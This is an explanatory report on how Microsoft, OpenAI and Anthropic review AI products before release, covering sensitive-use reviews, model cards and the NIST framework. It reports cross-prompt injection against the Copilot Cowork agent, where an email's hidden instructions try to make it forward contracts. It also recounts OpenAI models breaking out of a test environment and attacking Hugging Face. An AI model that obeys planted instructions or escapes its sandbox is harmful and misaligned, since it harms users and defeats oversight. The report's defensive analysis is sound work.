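# Pre-release review of sensitive AI uses, model cards and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

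## What are sensitive-use reviews, model cards and the NIST framework?

Companies use sensitive-use reviews, model cards and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework to try to find and reduce the dangers of an AI product before customers or the public can use it. All three apply to many kinds of AI, but much current practice concerns generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or computer code in response to a request.

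In a sensitive-use review, specialists inside a company examine a product that could seriously affect people's rights, safety or life chances, and decide whether it may go ahead and with what changes. A model card is a document in which the developer records what a model is for, how it performed in tests and where nobody should use it. The NIST AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US federal agency. Companies use it to organise how they find, measure and reduce risk.

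Sensitive-use reviews, model cards and the NIST framework are easy to confuse. A company that says it is "aligned with NIST" has described how it organizes its work, but a customer still does not know whether anyone examined the product on sale. Similarly, a product can have a long and careful model card even if no reviewer had the power to hold back its release.

### A health chatbot from idea to release

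Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes how the company prepared Copilot Health, a chatbot that answers questions about symptoms, for release. People already ask more than 50 million health questions a day through Microsoft's consumer products. Copilot Health would let them ask in one place, with their health records and fitness tracker data available.

A team in this position writes an impact assessment at the idea stage. This structured document covers the intended uses, the people affected, the possible harms and the planned safeguards. In its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), NIST recommends such assessments for understanding harm in a specific context and points out that the people harmed are not always the users. With a health chatbot, for example, the person harmed could be a child whose parent typed the question.

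Copilot Health went through a sensitive-use review because health is a sensitive subject. The product team and Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, which runs these reviews, identified two main risks: the chatbot might base its answers on poor sources, or it might answer without enough information about the user. Microsoft gives the example of a user who reports calf pain but doesn't mention a recent long-haul flight. Long journeys raise the risk of a blood clot in the leg, so an answer about strained muscles could be correct in general but dangerous for this user.

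The team next ran large automated tests that clinical and safety experts had helped design. More than 250 licensed clinicians from over two dozen countries, along with members of the public, judged the product for clarity, tone, helpfulness and safety. The team also did red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system behave harmfully. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), the companion volume on generative AI usually called the Generative AI Profile, distinguishes red teaming by the general public, by specialists, by a mixture of the two, and by people working with an AI system. A health chatbot probably needs both public and specialist red teaming, because a layperson may not spot a wrong dose and a doctor may not phrase questions the way a frightened patient does.

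The safeguards addressed both risks. The team chose its sources using a credibility framework published by the National Academy of Medicine, and the product shows answer cards by Harvard Health for more than 500 common conditions and treatments. The chatbot also asks follow-up questions, such as how long a symptom has lasted, to fill gaps in what users reveal.

The risk that remains after safeguards is called residual risk. For example, a user may still forget the flight when asked. NIST wants providers to document this risk, partly because doing so makes them fully consider what they are about to release and partly so that users can learn what might go wrong.

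A card is the natural place for that record. A model card covers the underlying model. Some developers publish a longer system card, which covers the model, its safeguards, its safety tests and the reasons for releasing it. An application card describes the finished product. Microsoft mentions no card in its account of Copilot Health, but it published an application card for Copilot Cowork, which can send emails and schedule meetings. Cowork is an agent, meaning an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks over several steps.

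A release gate is a point in development that a product may not pass until it meets stated conditions or a named person approves it. In May 2026 Microsoft opened Copilot Health to selected US users aged 18 and over, the population it had studied in its user research.

Microsoft uses the NIST framework's four headings (govern, map, measure and manage) to organize its work. It adds a release step in which central teams check that the other steps have been completed.

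The case is limited evidence because it is Microsoft's own account. Microsoft describes what the team tested but doesn't give the results, an error rate or a pass mark, or name anyone who could have refused the release. Readers can see where each practice enters the process, but not how bad the results would have had to be for Copilot Health to stay unreleased.

### Models, platforms and applications

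A model is the trained component that turns an input into an output. A platform is a set of services that developers use to adapt models and build products on them. An application is what a person uses, and it may combine several models, some of them from other companies. Among Microsoft's products, MAI-Thinking-1 is a general-purpose model, Foundry Agent Service is a platform service and Copilot Health is an application.

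The same model can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another. Language models sometimes produce false statements that sound confident, a fault that NIST calls confabulation. NIST describes it as a natural result of how these models work, since they predict the next word from patterns in their training data. An invented detail in a party invitation is a nuisance, but NIST warns that one in a summary of a patient's records could lead a doctor to the wrong diagnosis or treatment. NIST therefore separates model-level risks from application-level risks, and adds that the two may need different measures.

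When Microsoft's engineers tested the image generator MAI-Image-1 without filters, hostile prompts could produce a limited set of harmful images. Filters on the prompts and on the finished images then caught most of the problem, according to Microsoft, and the team added further detectors for what still got through. Customers can build its successor, MAI-Image-2, into their own products through Microsoft's Foundry platform, where the company added filters and tightened the rules on images involving children. Consumers use it in Bing Image Creator, where the product team added its own checks on prompts and outputs. Test results for the bare model alone would give a poor idea of how Bing Image Creator behaves, and results for Bing would be little help to a customer building something else on Foundry.

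Responsibility is similarly divided between the developer, which builds a model or product, and the deployer, which puts it to use. Microsoft is both for Copilot Health, but if a clinic buys a chatbot and offers it to patients, the clinic is the deployer. NIST observes that developers often do not know how customers will use a system, while deployers may not realise that their use carries risks the developer never considered. The two may also measure risk differently. Microsoft recently rewrote its internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, adding a separate chapter on deployment for the first time, alongside the one on development.

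### Where the practices came from

In 2018 several large technology companies, including Microsoft and Google, published principles for AI. Principles like these name values such as fairness and accountability but don't specify who checks a product, when, or against what. Microsoft drew on its principles to write the first version of its Responsible AI Standard in 2019, and its sensitive-use team has handled cases since that year.

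Model cards began with a research paper, *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which was presented at a conference in January 2019 and responded to a series of failures in commercial systems. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition failed to detect her face, and she and other researchers later showed that such systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women. These faults came to light only after the systems were in use, when the people affected complained. Buyers had almost no information by which to judge the systems beforehand, which Mitchell and colleagues thought especially serious in fields such as health care, employment and policing.

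"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposes that each released model come with a one- or two-page record that gives test results for different groups of people and lists unsuitable uses. The idea of listing unsuitable uses came from warning labels on food and toys. The paper's two sample cards cover models with one narrow task each, detecting smiles and detecting toxic comments. A model that can discuss many subjects, such as tax, poetry and chest pain, is much harder to describe in two pages.

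Congress called for the NIST framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST spent 18 months developing it with organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government, more than 240 of them according to its resource-centre page, *AI Risk Management Framework*. It released the framework on 26 January 2023, about eight weeks after ChatGPT came out, and dealt with generative AI separately in the Generative AI Profile of 26 July 2024. A profile applies the general framework to one setting or technology. This one covers twelve risks, and testing before deployment is one of its four main concerns.

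Version 1.0 is still the current text, but NIST is revising it, according to the framework's main page, *AI Risk Management Framework*. This is partly because the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST repeats this instruction above the online text of its *Executive Summary*. The framework's name may also soon look odd. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, explains that an executive order of September 2026 requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", though legal definitions stay the same for now. The framework keeps its old title on NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page that the agency updated the day after the order.

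### What counts as a release control

A company can do all of the above and still have nothing that could stop a launch. A practice can control a release only if it is a required step, its conditions are stated in advance, and a person or group can refuse approval.

If any one of these is missing, the health chatbot goes out anyway. A team that is behind schedule will skip an optional review. If nobody has written down how many unsafe answers are too many, almost any test result can pass. And if the reviewers can only advise, the head of the product can launch despite their objections. NIST considers it best practice to separate the people who verify a model from those who build and use it. The same reasoning suggests that the power to refuse a launch should not rest only with whoever promised the launch date.

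A document that appears after launch does not control release, however good it is, because nobody held the product back for it. It may still help customers, researchers and courts. Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards as disclosure and did not make release depend on them. A card can become part of a control if a company bars release until the card is complete and assigns someone to check it. Impact assessments and red teaming also supply evidence, but they can stop a release only if a rule connects their findings to a decision.

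The NIST framework is voluntary and does not meet the test by itself either. Its central chapter, which an online archive of AI laws and policies reproduces as AGORA's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, warns that the suggested actions "do not constitute a checklist". NIST writes that where risks are unacceptable, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage them. But it prescribes no level of acceptable risk. A company can base a strict pre-release review on the guidance, but where law or industry rules do not settle the matter, it has to decide for itself which risks are unacceptable. NIST acknowledges this, and adds that using the framework will not by itself create accountability or the right incentives.

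Release is often a series of steps, so it matters which step a release gate comes before. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) describes six levels of access, from least to most open: systems that only the developer can use, staged release, hosted products, access for other companies' software, models that anyone can download, and systems that are open in every part. (She uses "gating" to mean limits on who gets access, not a release gate.) She also found no common standard for responsible release and no body to set one, so developers were largely working out their own.

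Her examples show why the order of the steps matters. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, and studied the possible harms as it went. Stability AI tried something similar in 2022 with the image generator Stable Diffusion, offering it first as a hosted service, but the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) leaked 12 days later. Because a company cannot recall weights that others have copied, it has to make any decision to refuse release before the weights leave the company. It can still withdraw or repair a hosted product such as Copilot Health if the product turns out to give dangerous advice.

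## Which AI uses does Microsoft review before release, and how?

Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes two reviews that a product may undergo before release. Teams that build generative AI submit their risk management plans to experts elsewhere in the company, who can recommend or require changes. Products that could cause serious harm, whether generative or not, go through a sensitive-use review like the one for Copilot Health.

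### The three criteria

Microsoft sends a product to sensitive-use review if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any one of three things:

- It could have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities. Microsoft's example is a system that helps decide who gets priority for health care.
- It could cause significant physical or psychological injury, as a safety alert system in a factory might if it missed a hazard.
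- It could restrict or undermine someone's human rights. Computer vision in public spaces, for instance, could restrict the right to assemble.

Because foreseeable misuse counts, a team can't avoid review by saying that it built the product for something harmless. But "consequential" and "significant" leave a lot to judgment, and Microsoft gives examples rather than a threshold. A tool that ranks job applicants plainly affects their life opportunities, but it's harder to say whether one that rewrites their cover letters does.

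The 2025 report lists the same criteria in almost the same words. In the second version of its Responsible AI Standard, Microsoft (2022) stated a broader aim of finding any system that might significantly harm "people, organizations, and society", whereas the current criteria all concern harm to individuals. A separate policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, covers highly capable models that could threaten national security or public safety on a large scale.

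Microsoft also teaches its criteria to other organisations. The current version of its training page *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* presents them as a way to spot cases that may need "more guidance, escalation, or controls before proceeding". An older version mentioned only guidance. The newer wording is stronger because a team can ignore guidance more easily than a control required before it proceeds, but the change may reflect better editing rather than a new policy.

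Microsoft closely reviews some technologies whatever product they appear in. In the blog post that introduced the 2022 Standard, Microsoft (2022) said it would carefully analyse every AI system that purports to infer people's emotional states, whether from their faces or by other means. Experts had pointed out that scientists do not agree on what "emotions" are, and that such inferences may not hold across regions or groups of people. Here Microsoft asks whether a system works before asking whom it might harm. Safeguards can't make it fair to judge a call-centre worker with software that can't reliably tell whether she is angry.

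### Restricted and unsupported uses

Microsoft may allow a sensitive use after review. A restricted use is one that it has already banned or placed under special limits. Under the 2022 Standard, a team whose system met the definition of a restricted use had to record this in the impact assessment and follow the requirements for that use. Microsoft now says that deployments in restricted categories "cannot proceed", at least when it is deploying another company's AI application.

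In 2024 Microsoft expanded its list of restricted uses to cover the practices that the EU AI Act prohibits, such as social scoring. It sent engineering teams a questionnaire to find systems already on the market that might break the new rules, and kept the questions in its internal workflow tool so that teams would answer them for new systems too. It also banned customers from using its AI services for social scoring.

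An unsupported use is one that the developer did not design or test the product for. The 2022 Standard requires teams to publish such uses among a system's limitations. If a team promised a use but the evidence for it is missing or is later refuted, the team must either withdraw the use from its customer materials and warn current customers, close the gap, or discontinue the system.

Microsoft may fully support a sensitive use, and an unsupported use may be harmless, but some uses are both sensitive and unsupported. For example, Microsoft tells customers not to use Copilot Cowork to diagnose patients, and a product built to diagnose patients would meet the injury criterion for sensitive uses. Microsoft must review sensitive uses before release, but it mostly relies on customers to avoid unsupported ones.

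Microsoft sells a few services, including facial recognition and its custom voice generator, only to customers it has approved, and it may ask them to register each use beforehand.

### The Responsible AI Standard

Microsoft uses the criteria to decide which products get extra attention, and its Responsible AI Standard sets out what teams have to do. The company published the second version of the standard in 2022, three years after the first and five months before ChatGPT came out. It added requirements for generative AI in 2023 and, over the next two years, separate guidance on topics such as AI that remembers its users and agents that operate a computer.

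The 2026 redesign brings these additions into one structure. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams worked on it, and Microsoft compared it with more than 100 enacted and proposed laws. The new Standard has core requirements, which apply to every model, platform service or application, and scenario requirements, which apply only to certain technologies or situations. Cowork, for example, must meet the core requirements for applications and the scenario requirements for agents. Because these are separate, Microsoft can change the rules for agents without rewriting everything else. A team must first "know" its technology, which means working out which capabilities or uses call for extra steps.

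Engineers use threat modelling to work out how a system could fail or be attacked, and Microsoft has developed a new form of it for agents. Its engineers consider whether an agent could misuse a tool, gain permissions it should not have, store false information in its memory or interfere with another agent. The company's security rules, which run alongside the Standard, also cover each agent's identity, its access to data, the logs of its actions and a reliable way to shut it down.

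The Sensitive Interactions Policy is another set of scenario requirements. It covers the social and emotional risks of talking to products that combine open-ended conversation with memory and personalisation across sessions. Teams must use techniques that prevent the AI from behaving as if it were human, and set boundaries that help users avoid "emotional entanglement". Young users get stronger protection. Safeguards in consumer products include filters, planned responses to talk of suicide or self-harm, age limits and parental controls.

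This policy will be harder to apply than a ban on violent images. If a chatbot remembers that a user's mother has died and asks about her a week later, some people would find it kind and others would see it as the start of an unhealthy attachment. Microsoft says it is still discussing with universities, civil society and other companies how to define such risks and measure whether safeguards reduce them.

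The Office of Responsible AI has an Emerging Technologies program for capabilities that no formal policy covers yet. Its staff study new capabilities and give product teams early guidance, some of which later becomes part of the Standard. Microsoft dates the program to 2025, but its report for 2024 describes a team with nearly the same name already drafting guidance on audio, image editing and agents. The launch probably formalized work that had already begun.

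Microsoft published the individual requirements of its 2022 Standard. Its 2026 report describes the structure of the redesign but doesn't list the individual rules. The 2022 text is therefore the better guide to exactly what a team must do, though some of its rules may have changed.

### From intake to release

To begin a review, an employee answers a few factual questions about the product on a form. Microsoft's internal system uses the answers to set a risk level and send the team the matching requirements. The questions are factual so that people who are not specialists in AI risk can answer them. Because the product team supplies the answers, a team that leaves out a feature may get lighter requirements. Microsoft has added quality checks to catch such mistakes but does not report how many it finds.

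Under the 2022 Standard, the team must also show its impact assessment to reviewers designated by its own part of the company, and it must "secure all required approvals" before development starts. The team must update the assessment at least once a year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before each new stage of release.

If the answers meet one of the three criteria, the team reports the product to the Office of Responsible AI. Its specialists have backgrounds in engineering, cybersecurity, law, social science, international relations and other fields. For difficult cases, they can consult a Sensitive Uses Panel of experts from elsewhere in Microsoft, including specialists in human rights and privacy. A review ends with a list of requirements for the product. Microsoft says these requirements often go beyond the general rules.

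For example, reviewers set requirements for Smart Impression, a tool that drafts the summary section of radiology reports. They and the product team worried that the tool might mention a finding that was not in the radiologist's notes. To meet the requirements, the team left the feature off by default and blocked drafts from entering a patient's record until a radiologist had approved them.

Microsoft then looks for faults. Its AI Red Team, a central group that works independently of the product teams, tests the systems the company considers riskiest. Product teams also do their own red teaming, with tools and advice from the central group. The AI Red Team carried out 67 operations in 2024 and more than 100 in 2025, so it can examine only a small share of what the company releases.

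After red teaming finds a fault, Microsoft measures how common it is. It usually has one AI system play a hostile user in conversations with the AI product under test. Another AI system labels the product's replies as harmful or acceptable, following instructions that human experts wrote. The team then calculates the share of harmful replies. If the labelling model flags 30 replies out of 3,000, for example, the rate is 1%. Microsoft compares the model's labels with labels from people and corrects the model where necessary.

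This method allows far more tests than people could run by hand, but the results depend on the accuracy of the labels. Microsoft reports that its own researchers found "significant validity gaps" in evaluations where one AI system judges another, and in common red-teaming measures. The researchers warn that these methods can lead to unreliable conclusions about safety. A measured harm rate of 1% could therefore mean that the product is fairly safe, or that the labelling model missed most of the harm.

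The team adds safeguards for the faults it has found. These may be filters, instructions to the model, limits on what the product can access, or a requirement that a person approve certain actions. The team then tests the product again, and reviewers examine the results.

It is much less clear who can refuse a release at this point than at the start. The 2022 Standard requires each team to define its own "Responsible Release Criteria", and missing them does not always stop the product. The rules on human oversight and fairness, for instance, do not require a team to delay release. If a system falls short on human oversight, the team works with its reviewers and, for a sensitive use, the Office of Responsible AI to plan how to manage the gap until the team can close it. If a product works worse for some groups, the team must try to improve it, record the factors that explain any remaining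 difference, and tell customers about that difference.

Reviewers may still have more power than this suggests. They could refuse to agree to a weak plan or insist that it include a delay, and the impact assessment must be reviewed again at each new release stage. In 2026 Microsoft described central oversight that checks whether teams have dealt with the risks "appropriately", but it did not say who makes the final decision. Each division has a corporate vice president who is accountable for its compliance and sits on the Responsible AI Council. Brad Smith, the company's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, lead the council. It meets every three months, which suits supervising the whole program better than deciding on individual launches.

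Microsoft does describe one case with a clear rule for stopping a release. Its marketing organisation runs an agent that answers customers' questions on the company's websites. The teams responsible for the agent want to release it, but they also decide whether to stop it. They test whether its answers are safe and match their sources, and they halt deployment if the results fall below their quality bar.

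Products that pass review usually reach the public in stages. A few chosen customers try a private preview, more people get a public preview, and general availability follows. Smart Impression's private preview covered 40,000 reports by more than 100 radiologists. Releasing in stages limits how many people an undiscovered fault can hurt and lets the team see how people behave outside a test. It also means some testing happens on real users, so the review before the first preview has to be good enough to protect them.

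### The number of cases

The sensitive-use team has handled over 1,900 submissions since 2019, and almost a quarter of them arrived between July 2025 and June 2026. Microsoft's two most recent reports cover periods separated by a six-month gap.

| | January to December 2024 | July 2025 to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI cases | over 1,300 | nearly 2,500 |
| Sensitive-use cases | total not given | over 450 |
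| What the sensitive-use cases involved | 77% used generative AI | over 30% concerned agents or similar autonomy; nearly 30% were custom products for particular customers |

The yearly number of generative AI cases has nearly doubled. The sensitive-use team now receives about nine cases a week, roughly twice its average for the years before July 2025. Microsoft has simplified its forms and trained more staff to prepare teams for review, which may help its experts keep up. But the company doesn't say how many reviewers it has or how long they spend on a case, so outsiders can't tell whether each product gets as much attention as before.

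In 2024 Microsoft received more sensitive-use cases from health and life sciences than from any other field. Many were tools that help medical staff with administration or decisions. For 2025–26 Microsoft breaks down only the custom products by industry. Nearly 21% of them were in health care and life sciences, which works out to about 28 products, and 10% were in financial services. The health figure excludes products for general sale, like Copilot Health.

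The totals are hard to interpret because Microsoft sometimes counts cases "submitted" and sometimes "reviews", and a team that submits a case may later drop the product. A rise could mean that the company is checking more carefully, or only that it is building more agents. Readers would learn most about the reviews from the number of products that reviewers refused, delayed or changed, but Microsoft doesn't include it.

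### Copilot Cowork

When Microsoft announced Copilot Cowork, it said the product helps its assistant "take action, not just chat". For example, a user might ask Cowork to research a supplier, write a summary and email it to five colleagues. Cowork had to go through a sensitive-use review because it can take actions like these. The three criteria don't mention agents by name, and Microsoft doesn't say which criteria Cowork met. The reviewers may have reasoned that people could foreseeably use an agent with access to a whole office's email for almost anything.

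The reviewers and the AI Red Team identified several main risks. Cowork could produce harmful content or make mistakes. Users could try to get it to break its rules, which is known as jailbreaking. Outsiders could also plant instructions in material that Cowork reads, which Microsoft calls cross-prompt injection. For example, an incoming email could contain hidden instructions to forward the user's contracts to a stranger. An agent that followed them could send the contracts, whereas a chatbot could only write a bad response.

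According to Microsoft's *Application card* for Cowork, the team tested whether Cowork finished multi-step tasks and used the right recipients, dates and files. They also tried to trick it into emailing the wrong people, skipping approval or going beyond its permissions. Other tests covered hateful, sexual and violent content, self-harm and copyrighted material. AI models judged many of the results, so the doubts that Microsoft's researchers have raised apply here, although the team also used other automated classifiers and some manual testing.

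Cowork's main safeguard is that it shows the user a preview and waits for approval before it sends an email, posts a message or schedules a meeting. It can access only data that the user can access, cannot delete files in the company's cloud storage, and warns the user when it detects a possible planted instruction. It also refuses requests to judge individual employees' performance, a use that could affect their life opportunities.

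According to the card, the approval step ensures that Cowork takes no irreversible action "without explicit human consent", but according to Microsoft's 2026 report, Cowork needs no further approval if the user already gave permission in the original instructions. The card also mentions a "Don't ask again" button, which covers all similar actions for the rest of a conversation. A user who clicks it after checking one harmless email has agreed to later emails without seeing them, so the approval step may no longer stop a planted instruction that takes effect afterward. Users can also schedule tasks to run automatically, and the card does not explain who approves an email when the user is away.

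Customers are responsible for other limits. The card warns against uses that could cause serious injury or affect someone's access to work, credit, housing or health care. These warnings closely match two of the three sensitive-use criteria. Users can write up to 50 extra skills for Cowork, which Microsoft does not check. Anthropic makes the models, so a customer who wants to know their weaknesses also has to read Anthropic's system cards.

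Cowork first appeared in late March 2026 in Frontier, an early-access program. Microsoft warns that features in the program are still in development and may change. Cowork became generally available for work and school accounts in June, but Microsoft offers the version for personal accounts only as a preview.

Neither the card nor the 2026 report gives a test score. Microsoft says the results showed "a higher degree of resistance" to the main risks, but doesn't say what it is comparing them with. The company did publish such figures in its 2025 report for one of its Phi-4 models. The model inferred sensitive traits from people's voices in 27% of test prompts, and an added safety instruction cut this to 0.4%. With similar figures for planted instructions, a business could judge much better whether to let Cowork read its email.

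### Copilot Health

Microsoft reviewed Copilot Health because its subject is sensitive, but the injury criterion also seems to apply, since a wrong answer about a symptom could lead someone to put off urgent treatment. In Microsoft's analysis of Copilot use, nearly one in five conversations about health involved someone assessing their own symptoms.

Microsoft could reduce the medical risk of Cowork by telling customers not to use it for diagnosis. It could not do this with Copilot Health, which exists to discuss symptoms. The team also could not copy the main safeguard in Smart Impression, where a radiologist checks every draft, because the person reading Copilot Health's answer is usually a patient trying to find out what is wrong.

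The team therefore had to make the answers themselves safer, by steering the chatbot towards credible sources and having it ask follow-up questions. But the Harvard Health answer cards cover only common conditions and treatments, so someone with a rare disease may not get one. The chatbot asks follow-up questions only with the user's consent, and a frightened or impatient person might decline.

Microsoft wrote in its 2025 report that reviews of health products often focus on accuracy and on over-reliance, the danger that users will trust the output too much. But it does not list over-reliance among the two main risks it names for Copilot Health. Better sources could make over-reliance worse, because a person who sees the Harvard name beside an answer may be less likely to call a doctor.

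Microsoft doesn't say how often the clinicians who tested Copilot Health found an answer unsafe, how often they disagreed with each other, or whether the chatbot recognised emergencies. It also mentions "a new external testing framework" for Copilot Health without naming it. For Smart Impression, Microsoft reported that by the end of the public preview, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged and almost three quarters with no more than minor edits. These figures show how useful doctors found the drafts, but a busy radiologist can also accept a draft that is wrong.

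Copilot Health also has a certificate under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. An independent auditor awards the certificate after examining how a company manages its AI risks. It is evidence that Microsoft follows an orderly process, but it is not a test of the chatbot's medical advice.

Before release, Microsoft's team studied what people from different socio-economic backgrounds expected from the product and how they viewed its safety. The product was first released to selected US adults, which kept it within the group the team had studied, although an adult can still ask about a child's symptoms. Microsoft plans to use feedback from these first users to improve the product, but has not said what results it would need before giving more people access.

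## Who decides on a release at other AI companies?

Microsoft's sensitive-use reviewers start with how a product will affect people's lives. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have published release policies that mostly start with what a new model can do. The two approaches catch different dangers, so a company can be strict about one kind and lax about the other.

### Reviews of uses and reviews of capabilities

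In a use-based review, reviewers ask where a product will be used and whom it could hurt there. They look closely at a system that sorts loan applications, even if the model inside it is ordinary, because a wrong answer can keep someone from getting a mortgage. In a capability-based review, reviewers test whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into computer systems, or whether it could escape human control. They run these tests regardless of which product the model is meant for.

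Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) lists three capabilities that the company tracks under its Frontier Governance Framework: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with serious cyberattacks, and the ability to complete expert-level tasks alone. A model that Microsoft rates as low or medium risk may be released with appropriate safeguards, but one rated high or critical first needs further review and stronger protection.

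A review based only on capabilities would miss most of what Microsoft's sensitive-use team looks for. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defines "severe" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A hiring tool that marks down older applicants does real harm, but far less than that. The harm is also not new, and it builds up slowly among people who may never learn why they were rejected.

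OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in 2025 because it did not fit these criteria. The company said it would handle political manipulation through its usage rules and study emotional effects separately. A chatbot that a lonely teenager comes to depend on could therefore pass this review.

A use-based review, by contrast, can miss dangers that come from a model's capabilities. If a company releases a model as a coding assistant, reviewers can foresee that people might use it for hacking, but they can't judge how serious that risk is until someone measures how well the model finds security flaws. Reviewers also need a product with intended users, and a model can do damage before there is one, in which case a list of sensitive uses doesn't help much. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, recounts such a case from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's own models broke out of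 a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's framework applies to any new or changed deployment that could plausibly reach a danger threshold its existing safeguards don't cover. That includes every frontier model it plans to release, and much more capable agents, even if only OpenAI's own staff will use them. It also includes changes to older models, such as releasing the weights or letting customers retrain a model on their own data.

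The company tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research, and sets two thresholds for each, "High" and "Critical". In biology, for example, a model reaches High if it could meaningfully help someone with only basic training make a known biological threat. It reaches Critical if it could help an expert create a dangerous new one, or if it could carry out the whole process itself with the right equipment. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

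OpenAI's review begins with automated tests. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, because an attacker may find a way around the refusals. They send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from different parts of the company. If the results are unclear, the group can ask for a "deep dive", which may involve laboratory studies or outside evaluators.

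For a model that crosses a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways severe harm could happen, match each to a safeguard, give evidence that the safeguard works, and estimate the residual risk. The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group cannot refuse a release. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and may accept the residual risk. OpenAI's leadership can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". Leadership chooses the group's chair and appoints its members for one-year terms, so a member who objected too often might not be reappointed.

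The board is above the chief executive and may reverse a decision. At OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee, which the company announced in May 2024, oversees major model releases (OpenAI, 2025). Employees can report suspected breaches of the framework and ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, so an executive who overruled the group would probably have to assume that colleagues would find out.

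The framework also has an exception for competition. If another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions, and it would be deciding while losing customers to a competitor. Fortune (2025) described the exception more broadly, reporting that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. It also reported that the changes to the framework split safety experts.

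In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, mainly to meet new laws. It sets a much lower threshold for harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. It also covers manipulation again, though OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and expects to rely more on monitoring after release than on tests before it. Under the framework, if residual risk is above the acceptable level, OpenAI does not deploy the model without further safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, the company records why, and under what conditions that reasoning might no longer hold. The document refers back to the 2025 framework for who makes the decision.

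OpenAI's 2025 framework set no safeguards for models that reached its Critical threshold in cybersecurity. It only committed the company to halt further development until it had specified some. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and was preparing a new version of the framework. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the threshold. OpenAI had made its commitment when the threshold was still distant, and had to work out the details with a valuable model already waiting.

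The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July 2026. OpenAI denies this. According to Constantin, both say that senior staff in existing teams now handle subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI says these staff all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Constantin worries that no single team has an overall view of the risks any more. That makes the Safety Advisory Group more important, since its members may be the first people to read all the results together.

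OpenAI has begun to give outside assessors closer access to its models. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that will examine the models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from a secure space on OpenAI's premises. The rules cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had promised outside researchers. OpenAI's 2025 framework treats outside opinion as optional evidence for the Safety Advisory Group, so these assessors may influence a release without taking part in the decision.

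OpenAI looks for everyday harms before release, mainly through red teaming. OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* reports that more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, worked on GPT-4o for months before its launch. After release, OpenAI's platform safety teams write the usage policies and act against customers who break them. This differs from Microsoft's practice of examining a health product as a health product. A clinic that builds a symptom checker on an OpenAI model has to follow the usage policies, but the Preparedness Framework doesn't require anyone to review the clinic's product.

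### Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. The first version of Anthropic's policy required the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability.

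The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from October 2024, required staff who believed that a model was still below the threshold to argue for this in a Capability Report. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer then made the final decision. Staff could also report possible breaches of the policy anonymously to the same officer, who might therefore receive a complaint about a decision he or she had helped to make. Anthropic widened the reporting channels in early 2026.

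Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, presenting the new version as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026). The company now publishes Risk Reports, which estimate the risk from all its deployed models together, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for its safety work. In April it added a clarification that it remains free to pause development even where the policy does not require it. This is weaker than the 2023 promise because it leaves the company free to continue.

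In its public history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) does not say who approves a release under the new version. It describes a bigger role for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect members of its board. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group itself decides whether to ask for an independent opinion. The Trust's new powers concern the reports, and Anthropic does not mention a veto over a launch.

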